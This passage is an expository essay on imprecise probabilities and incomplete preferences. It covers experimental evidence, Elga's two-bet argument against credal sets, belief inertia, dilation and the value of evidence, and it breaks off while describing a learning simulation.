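Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked about incompleteness directly. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. Another paid $14 if it was not and $2 if it was. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent between the two if the probability of a verb were about 0.36, so bounds of 0.3 and 0.5 on that probability would make them incomparable.

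For each pair, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same or answer that they didn't know. To give subjects a reason to answer carefully, Nielsen and Rigotti told them an algorithm would learn their preferences from their answers and later use those preferences to choose a gamble for them. The algorithm ignored any question they answered with "don't know".

About 39% of subjects answered that they didn't know at least once, but this made up only about 3% of all answers. Subjects seemed to distinguish not knowing from indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% answered that they didn't know. They also tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payoffs and uncertainty between gambles with very different payoffs.

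The credal set explains little of this incompleteness. Nielsen and Rigotti asked subjects for their probability of a verb and whether they were certain of it. Of those who were unsure, 43% had answered "don't know" to at least one comparison, against 36% of those who were sure. Subjects who gave a wider range of probabilities were not significantly more likely to answer "don't know". One subject gave a definite probability of 0.40 but could not rank 14 pairs. When other subjects learned the true probability, 37% still failed to rank at least one pair. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from people's tastes, in this case how much risk they want to take. Bewley's theorem excludes that source by assuming that people can rank all lotteries with known chances.

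Cettolin and Riedl's subjects, by contrast, rarely used the random device more than once when they knew the probabilities. But Nielsen and Rigotti count a single "don't know" in 50 comparisons as incompleteness, while Cettolin and Riedl look for at least two uses of the device in 21 rows. Choosing between a chance of €15 and a sure €7.50 may also be easier than choosing between two uncertain gambles.

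Nielsen and Rigotti also had the same subjects make every comparison without the last two answers. Subjects completed the two versions in random order. When subjects stated a strict preference with all four answers available, 14% of the time they chose the other gamble in the version where they had to pick one, and 95% of subjects did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as a sign of hidden incompleteness. The 95% figure is weak evidence for this, since a person with a 6% chance of slipping on each of 46 comparisons would have about a 94% chance of at least one reversal. Stronger evidence is that reversals were most common on the questions that other subjects said they could not answer, although people may also make more mistakes on hard questions.

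### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 subjects who divided a budget among three assets, each paying out in one of three states. As in Ellsberg's urn, one state had a known probability of 1/3 and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Only 20 subjects made choices that perfectly fitted some complete ranking, and none made choices that perfectly fitted expected utility.

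To measure how close the others came, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much they would have to shrink the budgets to remove the inconsistencies. With expected utility, 28.6% of subjects needed a reduction of less than a tenth. With a broad class of models that use several probability functions, 68.2% did. Some of these models predict that people hold equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets over a range of prices, even though those people rank every pair of portfolios. A range of prices without trade therefore does not establish incomparability.

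Subjects chose about as consistently as those in a matching experiment with known probabilities. If people often had no ranking because their credal sets were wide, and then chose haphazardly, we would expect them to be less consistent when the probabilities were unknown. The similar consistency fits Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that beliefs are not the main source of incompleteness, but it could also arise if people settle incomparable choices in some regular way, such as always taking the safer portfolio.

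*Difficult Decisions* describes an experiment in which even very general classes of complete preferences could explain only some patterns of choice. Choices that did not fit expected utility usually did not fit these classes either. Subjects whose choices suggested incompleteness were also more likely to randomize deliberately, so the two explanations that Cettolin and Riedl tried to separate may often apply to the same people.

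Testing outside the laboratory is harder. Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, shows that checking whether choices fit some incomplete preference becomes computationally hard when the researcher cannot choose the menus. The methods in Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, require only aggregate choice data. They show how to use an instrumental variable (a factor unrelated to people's preferences that may still influence what they choose) to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

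### From behaviour to a norm

Maximality is meant to specify which choices are permissible, and experiments can test it only indirectly. At a price of 50, buying, selling and abstaining are all permissible, so nothing a person does violates the rule. Someone who always acts as if p were 0.5 also complies. A person can violate the rule only when the price is outside the range set by their probability bounds, for example by refusing to buy at 35, and the experimenter must know those bounds to recognize the violation.

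Experiments can't determine what those bounds should be, either. Cettolin and Riedl's subjects knew nothing about the mix of colours in the unknown urn. If a credal set should contain every probability that the evidence leaves open, theirs should have run from 0 to 1, making the urns incomparable in every row except the first and last. But they used the random device only about twice on average. Perhaps they had narrower credal sets, or perhaps they found many more rows incomparable and just picked an urn. Even if the experiment could distinguish between these explanations, it would not show whether a narrower set was justified.

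Nielsen and Rigotti found far more violations of transitivity when subjects had to choose, and indifference and incompleteness could account for about a third of these violations. Anyone who uses choices to judge people's welfare therefore has a good reason to let them answer "don't know", but the finding does not give people a reason to leave more pairs unranked.

Gilboa and colleagues suggest a closer link between evidence and norms, because they regard it as an empirical question which axioms people accept after hearing the arguments. An experimenter could test this with owners of the asset who have been offered 45, by explaining the arguments for inertia and for deciding by the lowest expectation, and recording how many owners change their minds.

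## Two bets offered one after the other

In the asset example, buying at 40 and selling at 60 would guarantee a gain of 20, yet a person with bounds of 0.4 and 0.6 may decline both trades. Elga (2010) uses a case of this kind in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* to argue against credal sets altogether. Bet A loses $10 if a proposition H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true.

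The person decides whether to take bet A and is then immediately offered bet B. They know in advance that both offers are coming, and they care only about money, valuing every dollar equally. Nothing happens between the offers to change their opinion about H, which might be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow.

### The thresholds

If H has probability p, bet A has an expected gain of 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected gain of 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every value of p is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so a person with a single probability for H always takes at least one of the bets.

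Elga supposes that the probability of H runs from 0.10 to 0.80. Bet A's expected gain then ranges from −5 to 12.5 and bet B's from −7.5 to 10. If the person applies maximality to each bet separately, each is optional, so they may refuse both. Maximality permits refusing both only if the interval reaches down to 0.4 and up to 0.6.

| Bounds on p | Bet A alone | Bet B alone | May refuse both? |
|---|---|---|---|
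| 0.10 to 0.80 | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| 0.41 to 0.80 | Optional | Required | No |
| 0.10 to 0.59 | Required | Optional | No |
| 0.41 to 0.59 | Required | Required | No |

A person could escape this particular pair of bets by raising the lower bound to 0.41, but Elga notes that a similar pair exists for any imprecise probability. Bet A amounts to selling, for $15, a ticket that pays $25 if H is true, and bet B to buying that ticket for $10. Someone with bounds of 0.45 and 0.55 would take both bets. But they may decline to sell the ticket at $13.50 and then decline to buy it at $11.50, which gives up a sure $2. The most anyone can give up this way is the prize multiplied by the width of the interval, so tighter bounds reduce the problem but don't remove it. The maximum is $2.50 for this person and $17.50 for someone with bounds of 0.10 and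 0.80.

### Why Elga thinks probabilities should be sharp

The main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this situation takes at least one of the bets. Elga admits having no further argument for it, and asks the reader to picture someone who knows all the facts above and still turns down both.

Maximality is one of many rules that violate the premise. Elga counts Levi's rule, all of Walley's rules and several others as too permissive. Levi had considered a similar case and accepted the result, because he saw no obligation to use the same probability function in two separate decisions. Seidenfeld had heard that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2, and replied that cowards may be rational.

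A stricter rule could require people to bet according to the midpoint of their interval, here 0.45, and they would then take both bets. But they would also have to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is odd if the evidence is too thin to determine a probability. Elga (2012) adds in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the midpoint rule is even worse than the original paper claimed, because Sarah Moss had shown that the bets it recommends may not match those of any single probability function.

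The remaining rules connect the two decisions. Under one such rule, refusing bet A narrows the interval to [0.60, 0.80], and the person must then take bet B. Elga objects that people would have to change their opinions without new evidence. For example, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain just by choosing the poncho.

Another possible view is that people who refuse bet A must plan to take bet B, or that refusing both is irrational as a sequence even though each refusal is permissible. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she is offered bet B after refusing bet A, and in another she is offered only bet B. She has the same opinion about H and faces the same possible payoffs in both situations, so it seems that refusing bet B should be permissible in both or in neither.

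If each bet is optional when offered alone, and neither the other offer nor the response to it matters, then refusing both must be permissible. Elga rejects this result. He denies that both bets can be optional and concludes that perfect rationality requires a single probability. This requirement doesn't determine which probability a person should have, and it allows two people with the same evidence to have different ones.

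### Choosing among plans

The person could instead choose among four plans at the start. "Take both" is worth 5 and "take neither" is worth 0 under every function, so "take both" is unanimously preferred to "take neither" whatever the bounds. The other five comparisons depend on p.

| Plans compared | Break-even p | Ahead below it | Ahead above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both and A only | 0.4 | A only | Both |
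| B only and neither | 0.4 | Neither | B only |
| A only and B only | 0.5 | A only | B only |
| Both and B only | 0.6 | Both | B only |
| A only and neither | 0.6 | A only | Neither |

With bounds of 0.10 and 0.80, these five pairs are all incomparable, and the maximal plans are "A only", "B only" and "take both". With bounds of 0.41 and 0.80, the maximal plans are "B only" and "take both", the same combinations the person could reach by deciding about each bet separately. The two methods disagree only about "take neither", and only when the interval includes both 0.4 and 0.6.

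A person who follows maximality may refuse both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014), explains that the person never faces a choice between taking both bets and taking neither. When bet A is on offer, they have yet to decide about bet B, and once they have refused bet A, they can no longer take both.

### Looking ahead

A person who uses Gamma-maximin with bounds of 0.10 and 0.80, and who knows that bet B is coming, can avoid refusing both bets by working out what they will do about bet B before deciding about bet A. If they had taken bet A, they would take bet B too, because holding both guarantees 5, while holding only bet A has a lowest expectation of −5. If they had refused bet A, they would also refuse bet B, because its lowest expectation is −7.5. Taking bet A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so they take bet A. Elga concedes that Gamma-maximin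 escapes the argument.

Chandler proves that it avoids the problem for any bounds, provided that the person knows their own credal set, is sure that the set will not change with respect to H, remembers the first choice and expects to choose rationally at the second. He also proves that maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance still permit refusing both bets under these conditions, so the first result supports unsharp probabilities but not maximality.

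Foresight does not help with maximality because bet B has the same expected gain, 25p − 10, whether or not the person holds bet A. If they expect to take bet B with the same chance in either case, it adds equally to both sides of the decision about bet A. The difference is still 15 − 25p, so they may still refuse. Chandler's example uses a credal set that contains only p = 0 and p = 1, and a person who expects to take bet B half the time. At p = 1, taking bet A is then worth −2.5 and refusing it is worth 7.5, which makes refusal permissible. (The proof gives the figures for p = 0, where taking bet A is better, but the conclusion is correct.)

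Looking ahead would matter if the person expected to be more likely to take bet B after taking bet A than after refusing it. With an upper bound of 0.80, bet A would be required only if the chance of taking bet B were more than 50 percentage points higher after taking bet A. With an upper bound of 0.65, a difference of more than 20 points would be enough. Maximality gives no reason to expect any difference, since bet B is optional either way.

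Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with imprecise probabilities can predict their own choices. Someone who has only glimpsed a large jar might answer on a whim when asked whether it holds at least 150 sweets, and could easily have answered differently. Mahtani thinks people respond similarly to bets at prices inside their probability range, and that a rule which settles every such bet leaves out the hesitation that credal sets were meant to represent. This is a good objection to Gamma-maximin as a description of hesitant people, but a weaker one against someone who has deliberately adopted the rule and can calculate what it will recommend. That person still has to rank every pair of acts, however, and will sometimes pay to avoid learning something relevant.

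### Permitted losses and required losses

Another reply is to accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Bradley (2019) reports in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that he and Katie Steele argued in 2014 that a decision rule is at fault if it requires someone to accept a sure loss, but not if it merely permits one.

Maximality passes this test, because it would require refusing both bets only if every p in the credal set were both above 0.6 and below 0.4, which is impossible. The same holds for any series of choices whose payoffs add up, provided the person learns nothing along the way. Maximality requires a choice only if it has a higher expected utility than the alternative under every probability function in the set. If it requires every choice in the series, the series as a whole also has a higher expected utility than any other under every function, so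 no other series could have been certain to turn out better.

Applying Bewley's inertia assumption to one bet at a time would remove this defence, because a person with bounds of 0.10 and 0.80 would have to refuse both bets.

Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, notes that Bradley and Steele also construct such cases for people with precise probabilities who cannot compare two kinds of good. If so, making probabilities precise would not remove the problem in every case. But the reply still leaves the person free to give up $5 for nothing. They cannot defend this by pointing to a state in which refusing both bets turns out better than taking both, because no such state exists.

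### Acting on one probability

Moss's own solution is that people with imprecise probabilities must act on a precise probability within their range, which she calls identifying with it. Someone who identifies with 0.3 takes only bet A, someone at 0.5 takes both, and someone at 0.7 takes only bet B. To refuse both, a person would have to act on a probability of at least 0.6 when offered bet A and at most 0.4 when offered bet B. Moss thinks people can rarely change their minds so quickly.

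Moss thinks refusing two good offers can be reasonable when more time passes between them. In an example that Lennertz quotes, your elderly mother must move in with either you or your sister, who lives in a distant city. You conclude she will probably be happier with you, so you decline to exchange five local bus tickets for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next morning, without new evidence, you lean the other way and decline to exchange 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Accepting both offers would have gained you a ticket, but it seems harsh to call you irrational.

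Lennertz interprets identifying with a probability as *accepting* it, which means taking it for granted in a particular inquiry without necessarily believing it. A student can accept Newton's laws in a mechanics class and Einstein's in a cosmology class an hour later, but switching between them in the middle of a problem would be irrational. Lennertz thinks bets A and B belong to the same inquiry, so it would be fickle to accept different probabilities for them.

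On this view, the bounds no longer determine what a person may do. Two people with the same credal set and the same offers can be permitted to do different things, because they have accepted different probabilities or divided their choices into different inquiries. Lennertz even allows people to accept a probability outside their range when this simplifies the calculation and makes no significant difference. Someone who puts the chance of rain between 51.073% and 54.924% might use 50%. That is harmless when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it would lead them to decline a $100 ticket on rain at $50.50, although buying it has positive expected value on every function in their credal set.

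### A test with Ellsberg's urn

Rules that forbid refusing both bets may also forbid choices that seem reasonable. Bradley tests them with two draws, with replacement, from Ellsberg's urn. A person can bet on red or blue for the first draw, and on "not blue" or "not red" for the second. Each bet pays 1, and the person must choose both before seeing either marble. Someone who dislikes unknown chances might bet on red and then on "not red", for a total expected value of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1.

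As before, no single probability function justifies both choices as strict preferences, so someone who identifies with one function cannot have both preferences. Bradley finds the same problem in two other rules that avoid refusing both of Elga's bets. Susanna Rinard's rule forbids any combination of choices that no function in the set permits. Under Sud's (2014) rule, people should avoid acts that could form part of such a combination. With bounds of 0.10 and 0.80 and bet A offered first, Sud's rule requires accepting bet A, because refusing it could lead to refusing both. If bet B came first, the rule would require accepting bet B for the same reason, so what the person must do depends on the order of the offers.

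Maximality does better on the basic test when applied to plans. Let b be the probability of blue. The only plans that can be worth more than "red, then not red", which is worth 1, are "red, then not blue", worth 4/3 − b, and "blue, then not red", worth 2/3 + b. Each is worth less than 1 for some values of b, so maximality permits "red, then not red". But Bradley also wants the pattern to hold when a small bonus is added. Suppose the person then chooses between a third pair of bets, one paying 1 on red and the other 1.03 on blue. The plan "red, not red, red" is worth 4/3, while "red, not blue, blue" is worth 4/3 + 0.03b. If the urn is known to hold at least one blue marble, the second plan is worth more under every probability in the set. If it might hold none, the plans tie at b = 0, and the strict test still permits the first.

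Applied to one choice at a time, maximality permits the pattern with or without the bonus, but it also permits refusing both of Elga's bets. Bradley suggests that the cases may differ because Elga's bets depend on a single event, while the urn bets depend on separate draws. Lennertz's explanation is that the urn choices belong to different inquiries, because a dislike of unknown chances favours a low estimate of blue in one and a high estimate in the other. Neither distinction helps when maximality is applied to plans, because it then adds up the expected values.

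### Remembering past choices

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) mention *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, which applies a version of maximality to whole plans. The person finds the permissible plans and picks one, perhaps by some further principle. Clifton and DiGiovanni give this as an example of how people with imprecise probabilities can avoid sure losses, and add that avoiding sure losses is not enough to recommend either this procedure or a precise probability.

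In the discussion under *Winning isn't enough*, a commenter asked what would happen if someone repeated the procedure at every step. With bounds of 0.10 and 0.80, they might plan to take only bet B, and so refuse bet A. Taking and refusing bet B would then be incomparable, so they might refuse it too and end up with neither. The reply conceded this, but added that to be consistent over time, the person must also rule out plans that were unanimously worse than another plan from their earlier perspective. Refusing bet B would complete the plan "take neither", which was worse than "take both", so they must take bet B.

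This requirement brings back Elga's objection that Sally may refuse bet B if it is the only offer but not if she has already refused bet A. Accepting bet B can also look like a bad choice at the time, since it has an expected loss of 7.50 at p = 0.10. She prefers none of her remaining options to refusing it, and the plan that ruled out refusal is no longer available.

However, the rule never requires an act that maximality forbids at the time, as long as the person learns nothing between choices. If every function now favored another way of continuing, switching to it would have improved the original plan under every function too, so that plan would not have been maximal. Memory of earlier choices only rules out some of the acts that maximality would otherwise permit. Elga thinks that a bare rule against breaking plans makes no more sense than a rule against breaking mirrors. But someone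 deciding between two incomparable acts needs some way to choose, and keeping to a maximal plan ensures that no other plan would have been certain to do better.

A further principle for choosing among plans can also cause problems. Suppose a person dislikes gambling, though not enough to count it in their utilities, and uses this dislike only to choose among permissible plans. They would rank taking neither bet highest, then one bet, then both. Maximality rules out taking neither because taking both is preferred to it, so the person takes one bet, even though one bet is not unanimously preferred to none and their own principle ranks it lower. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* found this structure strange enough to count against combining imprecise probabilities with maximality. The reply was that the essay was meant to cover only cases where the options favoured by the further principle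 are all permissible to begin with.

Clifton and DiGiovanni also mention a view on which the person needs no memory. According to Brian Hedden's *time-slice rationality*, the person deciding about bet B is in effect a different decision-maker from the one who decided about bet A, and has no duty to make the earlier choice turn out well. Each may then refuse the bet they are offered. The earlier decision-maker can still prevent the loss by committing the later one to bet B, if there is a way to do so.

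## New evidence can narrow the bounds or widen them

Elga's two bets came one right after the other, so the person learned nothing between them. People with a credal set usually respond to new evidence by conditioning each function in the set on it. This can move the bounds closer together or further apart, so evidence can make two acts comparable or incomparable.

### Learning from repeated trials

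Suppose a person can bet at even odds that the next trial in a series will succeed. Every trial has the same chance of success, but the person has no idea what it is. The break-even probability is 0.5.

Walley's *imprecise beta model* represents this ignorance with a set of beta distributions, a standard family of distributions over an unknown chance. Two numbers describe each distribution: t, the probability it gives to success on the first trial, and s, which measures how slowly it responds to evidence. After k successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

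(k + st)/(n + s).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency, k/n, and the starting value, t, with weights n and s. The model fixes s and lets t take any value between 0 and 1. The bounds therefore start at 0 and 1, and after n trials they are k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

| Successes | s | Bounds on the next success | Even-money bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 | 2 | 0.500 to 0.667 | Tie at the lower bound |
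| 6 in 10 | 1 | 0.545 to 0.636 | Preferred |
| 12 in 20 | 2 | 0.545 to 0.636 | Preferred |
| 12 in 20 | 4 | 0.500 to 0.667 | Tie at the lower bound |

The numbers in the first row are the default settings in *Package 'imprecise101'*, the manual for a statistical program. With these settings, the lower bound is exactly at break-even, so the result depends on how the rule treats ties. A slightly smaller s would make the bet preferred to declining, and a slightly larger one would make the two incomparable.

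The bet is preferred when successes outnumber failures by more than s. With s = 2, 53 successes in 100 trials are enough, although a fair coin produces at least that many about 31% of the time. The model's bounds can therefore be much narrower than the uncertainty about the chance of success.

### What s means and who chooses it

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, interprets s as a number of extra observations. The lower bound is the frequency of success after adding s failures to the record, and the upper bound is the frequency after adding s successes. With s = 2, six successes in ten observations give a lower bound of 6/12 and an upper bound of 8/12.

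The data don't determine s. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggests a value between 1 and 2. A common convention is to choose s so that one observation halves the initial gap between the bounds. Since the gap is s/(n + s), this gives s = 1. With s = 2, halving the gap takes two observations. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) uses the same convention in a related model and describes it as a subjective way to decide how cautious to be.

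Very small and very large values of s are both unreasonable, because a single success makes the next almost certain as s approaches 0, and the person never learns anything as s grows without limit. A value that suits one problem can also be wrong for another. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with failures that affect several components at once, finds that learning is too fast with s = 2 when a type of failure has not yet occurred. For example, if an engineer starts with bounds of 0.01 and 0.05 on the probability that a failure is of a certain type, and none of 38 recorded failures is of that type, setting s = 2 divides both bounds by 20.

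People accept an arbitrary s partly because the model's bounds don't depend on how the possible outcomes are divided into categories. Walley designed the general version, the imprecise Dirichlet model, for problems such as predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are unknown. If one of the first six marbles is red, a uniform prior gives the next red a probability of 2/8 when the categories are "red" and "other", but 2/9 when they are red, blue and green. With s = 2, the imprecise model gives bounds of 1/8 and 3/8 in both cases.

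Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, treats the choice of s as a matter of how much risk a person will take in forming opinions. Two people who have seen the same six successes in ten trials may then disagree about whether the bet is required. A larger s always gives bounds that contain those from a smaller s, so it can remove a preference but never reverse it. If the success rate stays at 60%, the disagreement ends with enough evidence, because the bet becomes preferred after more than 5s trials for any s.

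### Belief inertia

If the set contains every beta distribution, with no limit on s, the bounds stay at 0 and 1 whatever the person observes. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, a distribution that started at 0.1 with an s of one million still gives the next trial only about a 0.101 probability of success. Each distribution in the set would eventually approach the true chance, but at any time others have hardly moved. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*, and it would leave the even-money bet incomparable with declining forever. It differs from Bewley's inertia assumption, which is about choice.

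James Joyce, a philosopher who defends credal sets, accepts this result for a coin about which a person knows nothing. He says people who don't accept it can keep only the distributions that start inside some narrower interval and don't exclude any range of chances in advance. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that this doesn't work. If t must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the distribution with t = 0.25 and s = 14,000 gives the next success a probability of only 0.3 after 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. For any data and any value between 0.2 and 0.8, some distribution in the set gives the next success that probability, so the bounds never move inside the original interval.

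(Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio of st to s(1 − t) would make learning possible. But that restricts only t, so the theorem applies to this proposal too.)

Bradley identifies the lack of a limit on s as the real cause. If s has a maximum, the person can learn even when t may be anything between 0 and 1.

This solution assumes that people observe the results without error. Suppose instead they know they misread each result with some small probability. If t is close enough to 0, a run of successes is more likely to consist of misreadings than of real successes. For any finite record, some distribution in the set has a t that small, so the lower bound stays at 0, and by the same reasoning the upper bound stays at 1. Besides limiting s, they then have to keep t away from 0 and 1, as Joyce suggested.

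### Vallinder's general argument

Vallinder argues that belief inertia affects nearly every proposition if a credal set must contain all the functions compatible with the evidence. A few principles restrict the set before any evidence arrives. For example, a person who knows the chance of an event should adopt it as their probability, and one who knows an expert's opinion should defer to it. But because these principles apply only once the person knows some further fact, they leave the initial probability of every contingent proposition anywhere between 0 and 1.

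Narrowing the bounds therefore requires learning one of those further facts. A person must know that a coin's size and the time of day make no difference before working out its chance from its symmetry, and must know who the experts are before deferring to one. But the bounds on these further propositions also start at 0 and 1, and the person has no way to narrow them. Vallinder concludes that the bounds on any proposition stay at 0 and 1 unless the evidence entails the proposition or its negation.

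Under maximality, a ticket that pays 1 if such a proposition is true would be incomparable with any sure payment between 0 and 1. Only a few comparisons would survive, such as the one between a bet on four heads in a row and a bet on five.

Discarding functions that gave the evidence a probability below some threshold might avoid this problem. Vallinder objects that the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Suppose the threshold is 0.08 and a function gives E₁ a probability of 0.5 and E₂ a probability of 0.05, where E₂ entails E₁. If the person learns E₂ first, they discard the function. If they learn E₁ first, the function's probability for E₂ rises to 0.1, so they keep the function when they learn E₂.

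Vallinder prefers either to let people choose their initial set within limits or to attach weights to the probability functions, so that evidence can shift the weights even when the bounds don't move. The first option weakens a defence of maximality, in which a person who declines a bet because the lower bound is 0.39 could say that the evidence leaves that probability open. If the initial set is partly a matter of taste, so is the lower bound, at least until there is enough evidence to outweigh the choice.

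### Moss's constraints on the whole set

Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, replies to the problem of belief inertia by distinguishing two kinds of requirement on a credal set. A *pointwise* requirement applies to each function separately, such as that it give a fair coin a probability of 0.5. A *global* requirement applies to the set as a whole, such as that it contain at least one function giving the coin that probability. Moss argues that rationality can impose global requirements, including one that rules out sets that would prevent an agent from learning from evidence.

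One example, from Rinard, is an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one tenth are. If a person replaces the marble after each draw, every green marble drawn multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten. After six green marbles, a probability function that started at one in a billion still gives "all green" a probability of only about one in a thousand. With initial bounds of 0 and 1, the set always contains functions that started even lower, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1. If every function had started at 0.001 or higher, the lower bound would now be about 0.999.

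Bradley objects that the requirement can be pointwise, since each beta distribution either exceeds the maximum s or doesn't. This is true of any particular maximum. But the requirement that some maximum exist is global, because s is finite for every beta distribution yet has no maximum across the set of all of them. Moss can therefore explain what is wrong with that set without faulting any distribution in it. Her requirement doesn't determine the maximum, though, and when the bet is close to break-even, whether it is preferred depends on that maximum.

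### How evidence can widen the bounds

Suppose a person has a fair coin, and X is an unrelated event, such as rain in a distant city, whose probability x is between 0.1 and 0.9. A bet on heads costs 0.4 and pays 1. Every probability function in the set gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the bet has an expected gain of 0.1 and the person prefers it to declining.

After the toss, a friend who knows both results tells the person only whether "the coin landed heads" and "X happened" agree, meaning both are true or both are false. The probability of agreement is 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5, whatever x is. The probability that the statements agree and the coin landed heads is 0.5x, because X must also have happened. The probability of heads given agreement is therefore 0.5x/0.5 = x. Given disagreement, heads requires that X did not happen, so the probability of heads is 1 − x.

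Either answer widens the probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9, an effect called *dilation*. The bet's expected gain now runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so taking the bet and declining it are incomparable.

| Bounds on X | Heads, if they agree | Heads, if they disagree | Is the bet still preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 | No |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.61 | No |
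| 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.59 | Yes |
| 0.41 to 0.90 | 0.41 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.59 | Only if they agree |

For the bet to remain preferred, the lower bound on X must be above 0.4 if the two agree, and the upper bound must be below 0.6 if they disagree. Dilation occurs in every row, but it affects the choice only when the new range includes 0.4.

The bounds widen because the same answer supports heads under some functions and tails under others. Agreement is strong evidence for heads at x = 0.9 and equally strong evidence for tails at x = 0.1. Under each function, the probabilities of heads after the two possible answers still average 0.5.

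### White's objection

Roger White (2010) considers dilation a reason to reject credal sets. Molinari (2024) explains the argument in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*. If people know that they will rationally adopt some attitude after learning more, and the evidence isn't misleading, it seems they should have that attitude already. Someone with a single probability function meets this condition. In the coin example, the person's probability for heads is now exactly 0.5, but they know that the bounds will be 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the friend says.

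Joyce and Bradley reply that a range of values doesn't describe a person's whole attitude. After the person hears "agree", every function in their credal set gives heads and X the same probability, so the person is indifferent between a bet on heads and an equal bet on X. After hearing "disagree", the person finds these bets incomparable. The range for heads is the same in both cases, but the credal sets differ.

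Molinari thinks this answers White's argument, but that defenders of credal sets still need an account of how people should defer to their better-informed future selves. One principle, *Identity Reflection*, applies to the whole future set. If a person supposes that their future set will be a certain set, their present set on that supposition should be that set. Molinari proves that this holds for anyone who is certain to update by conditioning on whichever of several possible answers is true. In the coin example, supposing that the future set will be the "agree" set amounts to supposing that the friend says "agree".

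Identity Reflection shows that dilation is consistent with one kind of deference to a future self, but the practical difficulty for maximality remains. The person prefers the bet now and knows that they will lose this preference whichever answer they hear. The two future sets differ, but neither unanimously favors the bet.

### When free evidence is unwelcome

A person with a single probability function never expects to lose by looking at free evidence, because they can always make the same choice as before. With a credal set, whether they expect to lose depends on what they expect to do afterwards. For an X with bounds of 0.1 and 0.9, the table compares betting now, which is worth 0.1, with hearing the friend's answer first.

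| What the person will do after the answer | Expected value of hearing it first | Comparison with betting now |
|---|---|---|
| Bet either way | 0.10 | Equal |
| Bet half the time, either way | 0.05 | Betting now preferred |
| Decline either way | 0 | Betting now preferred |
| Bet only if the answer is "agree" | −0.15 to 0.25 | Incomparable |

Gamma-maximin and Bewley's inertia assumption both lead the person to decline after either answer. Someone who foresees this should be willing to pay up to 0.1 not to hear the answer. Maximality permits all four responses, so it makes free evidence unwelcome only to people who expect to respond in certain ways. Someone who has decided to bet regardless of the answer loses nothing by hearing it. As with Elga's bets, choosing a plan at the start avoids the problem, because declining after both answers is worse than betting after both under every probability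 in the set.

Another way to justify accepting free evidence is to assume, when evaluating it under each function in the set, that the person will later make the choices that are best according to that function. At x = 0.9, for example, the person would then expect to bet after "agree" and decline after "disagree", which is worth 0.25. But Moss shows that, under the same assumption, it can be impermissible to buy evidence that seems well worth its price.

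In her example, a person wins $100 for correctly guessing whether a proposition is true and loses $100 for guessing wrong. Before guessing, they can pay $20 to phone a friend who will tell them the answer. Their credal set contains two probability functions. One assigns 0.99 to the proposition and 1 to their guessing "true", while the other assigns 0.01 to the proposition and 1 to their guessing "false". Under both functions, the expected value is $98 for guessing without the call and $80 for calling first, so maximality forbids the call, even though the person has no settled view of what to guess.

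Requiring the set to be convex would not solve this problem, because taking the convex hull never changes a comparison between two acts. Moss suggests that it would, because the set would then include a function that gives the proposition a probability of 0.5. An equal mixture of the two functions is such a function, but it also gives the guess a 99% chance of being right, so guessing without the call is still worth $98.

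Moss's other solution does work. It requires the set to combine each opinion about the proposition with each prediction about the guess. This adds a function that assigns probability 0.99 to the proposition and probability 1 to the person guessing "false". Under that function, guessing without the call has an expected value of −$98, so the call becomes permissible, though not required. Moss defends the requirement by arguing that people usually have little evidence about which function they will end up acting on.

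### A simulation of learning by acting

So far, the evidence has arrived whatever the person chose. In July 2026, an entry in the essay competition that Thornley won described a simulation in which decision-makers had to act in order to learn. (An AI model wrote the essay and the program, and the person who entered them reproduced the results.)

In each of 300 runs, a decision-maker chose 500 times among ten interventions and a safe option worth 0. The interventions' true values came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half were harmful. Choosing an intervention gave a noisy reading of its value.

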